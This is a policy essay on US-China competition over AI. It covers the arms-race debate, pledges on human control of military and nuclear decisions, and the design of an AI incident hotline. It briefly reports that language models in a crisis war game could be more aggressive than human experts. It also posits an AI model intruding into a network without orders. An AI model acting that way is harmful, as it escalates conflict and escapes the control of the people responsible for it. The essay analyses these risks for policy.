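Politicians and newspapers often call the AI competition between the two countries an arms race. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, disputed the label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars generally reserve the term for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre found that military spending on AI was too small to qualify, and pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon.

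He thought that countries were instead in a security dilemma, in which each adopts military AI because it fears falling behind. He was particularly worried that warfare could become too fast for people to control, and that armed forces that believed they were in an arms race would cut their testing short, even if they were wrong.

Scharre made his argument before today's models and the war in Iran. The Chinese military's known AI contracts still fit his argument because they are tiny compared with its total budget, though they leave out classified work. Kempkey and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in August 2026 that arms race dynamics were already observable. They point to small wars, in which new AI capabilities prove useful and rivals rush to match them.

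The disagreement is partly about definitions, since rivals can copy each other's weapons without the rapid growth in spending that Scharre looks for. It also matters for the argument about opacity, because in the process Kempkey and colleagues describe, a government reacts to a capability it has just watched on a battlefield. They list how threatened great powers feel as one of five factors that appear in several of their routes to catastrophe, but they estimate the direction of each factor's effect, not its size.

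### What experiments have tested

Surveys and war games could in principle separate the effect of opacity from that of rivalry. Researchers could describe the same rival and AI system to all participants but tell only half of them what the system is for. Any difference in how threatened the two groups felt would come from uncertainty about the system's purpose.

In *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. The experiments were not about AI, but they found that both publics reasoned in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view did not reliably calm them and sometimes backfired. This is a reason to doubt that officials would relax if they understood how their own AI looks from abroad.

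*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then compared their choices with those of language models playing the same roles. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. The study is useful for deciding whether to let a model advise in a crisis, but it was not designed to test how people judge a rival's AI when they cannot see its purpose.

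### Public words and private beliefs

Official statements are weak evidence of what governments believe, because officials usually have some other reason to make them. The US Commerce Department needs a national security or foreign policy reason to restrict exports, so it would have given one in 2022 even if its main aim had been commercial. Chen runs a security ministry, whose importance grows with the threats it describes. Bessent was promoting the results of a presidential trip when he praised the agreement in Shenzhen.

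Lonergan notes that China treats the risks of AI as a matter of party and regime security as well as international security. When Chinese officials warn about AI escaping human control, they could therefore be addressing Chinese companies and local officials as much as foreign governments.

Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than public claims. American companies lose sales to chip controls, and Chinese developers give up useful computing when they decline to buy H200s. But these losses show only that a government or company cares about the outcome, and the motive could be profit or independence as well as fear. Yarhi-Milo could compare leaders' public claims with private documents because the archives had opened decades later, and historians will have to wait for similar records on AI.

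### Promises about human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed for the first time that people need to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers this an important point of agreement, even though both countries show signs of bringing AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The two developments are compatible because AI could analyse warnings of an attack and recommend a response while a person still made the final decision, perhaps with very little time to question the recommendation.

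Talks on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue within the two countries' existing economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, met at a bank's offices in New York.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese accounts.

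Even these short texts differ in minor ways, which shows how little wording the two sides had agreed on. The American text gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", and the Chinese text gives it as "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese government's English text kept "AI".

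The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover shared testing methods and a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents. The two leaders met there on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent announced they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

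The Chinese account of Xi's remarks on AI is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says he called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. That sentence does not mention weapons or military decisions. Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

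It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place. On November 24, five days after the leaders' meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round for November. The pledge Bessent described is therefore the only specific result on military AI so far, and it comes from one side. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these promises comes with a way to check compliance, apart from the obvious one of seeing whether meetings take place.

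| Promise | What each side would have to do | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, because command systems are secret |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Discuss risks and benefits | Whether the meetings happen |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Communicate about AI incidents | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the answer is true |
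| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026, in Bessent's account) | Keep people involved when AI contributes to a decision | Almost nothing, because a strike looks the same with or without human approval |

The wording of the November pledge also leaves unclear how much human involvement it requires. Bessent said at one point that people should take part in any military decision, and at another that no *major* operation should start without a person. A commander who approves a campaign of 1,000 strikes would keep the second promise even if software chose every target. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving each target would arguably keep both promises.

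Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. A definition would let each side say what would count as breaking a promise to keep such control, though it would not make the promise verifiable.

### What an incident channel could do

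Lonergan treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The agreements are meant to stop an accident from turning into a war that neither side wants. They place no limits on AI and would not change the balance of power.

In September 2026, Jiang and Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also proposes a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for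 AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang argues for a hotline with an example involving two defensive systems. One country's AI detects suspicious activity on a network and responds automatically. The other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. With a hotline, officials could explain that the first action was unauthorised or still under investigation.

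Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before testing a long-range ballistic missile. Each side could check these notices against its own radar and satellite data, so both could build a record of honest notices. But when a government reports that an AI model broke into a network without orders, the other side has no comparable way to check whether somebody gave the order.

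An unverifiable message may still be useful if an innocent government is more likely to send it than a guilty one. Suppose officials discover an intrusion into a nuclear command network and think there is a 30 percent chance it was deliberate. Suppose also that a deliberate attacker would call within an hour with a false excuse 40 percent of the time. The call's value then depends on how often an innocent government would manage to call that quickly.

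| | Innocent government calls within an hour 90 percent of the time | Innocent government calls within an hour 20 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the attack was deliberate, after a call | 16 percent | 46 percent |
| Chance the attack was deliberate, after silence | 72 percent | 24 percent |

The channel works as intended when a government can be relied on to call quickly. A call then nearly halves suspicion, and silence is a serious warning. If an innocent government usually takes days to respond, a prompt explanation looks rehearsed and increases suspicion. The most dangerous situation is when officials expect a quick call from a government that cannot make one, because they would take an innocent delay as a sign of guilt.

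Experience with the existing military hotline suggests that China might not answer a call in time during an AI incident, which could leave only minutes to respond. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

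The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. China's foreign ministry gives it to the arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies, while the treasury secretary has led the talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. The staffing matters because a call to a trade official would not help much in deciding whether to retaliate.

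A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the account, suggests that the two sides first define what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. The article also describes reporting as a way to build a record of cases from which both countries could learn how the risks develop.

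Through routine reports, each government would also learn how long the other normally takes to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. If the governments exchanged messages about minor incidents every month, each could judge the other's silence during a crisis against its usual response time.
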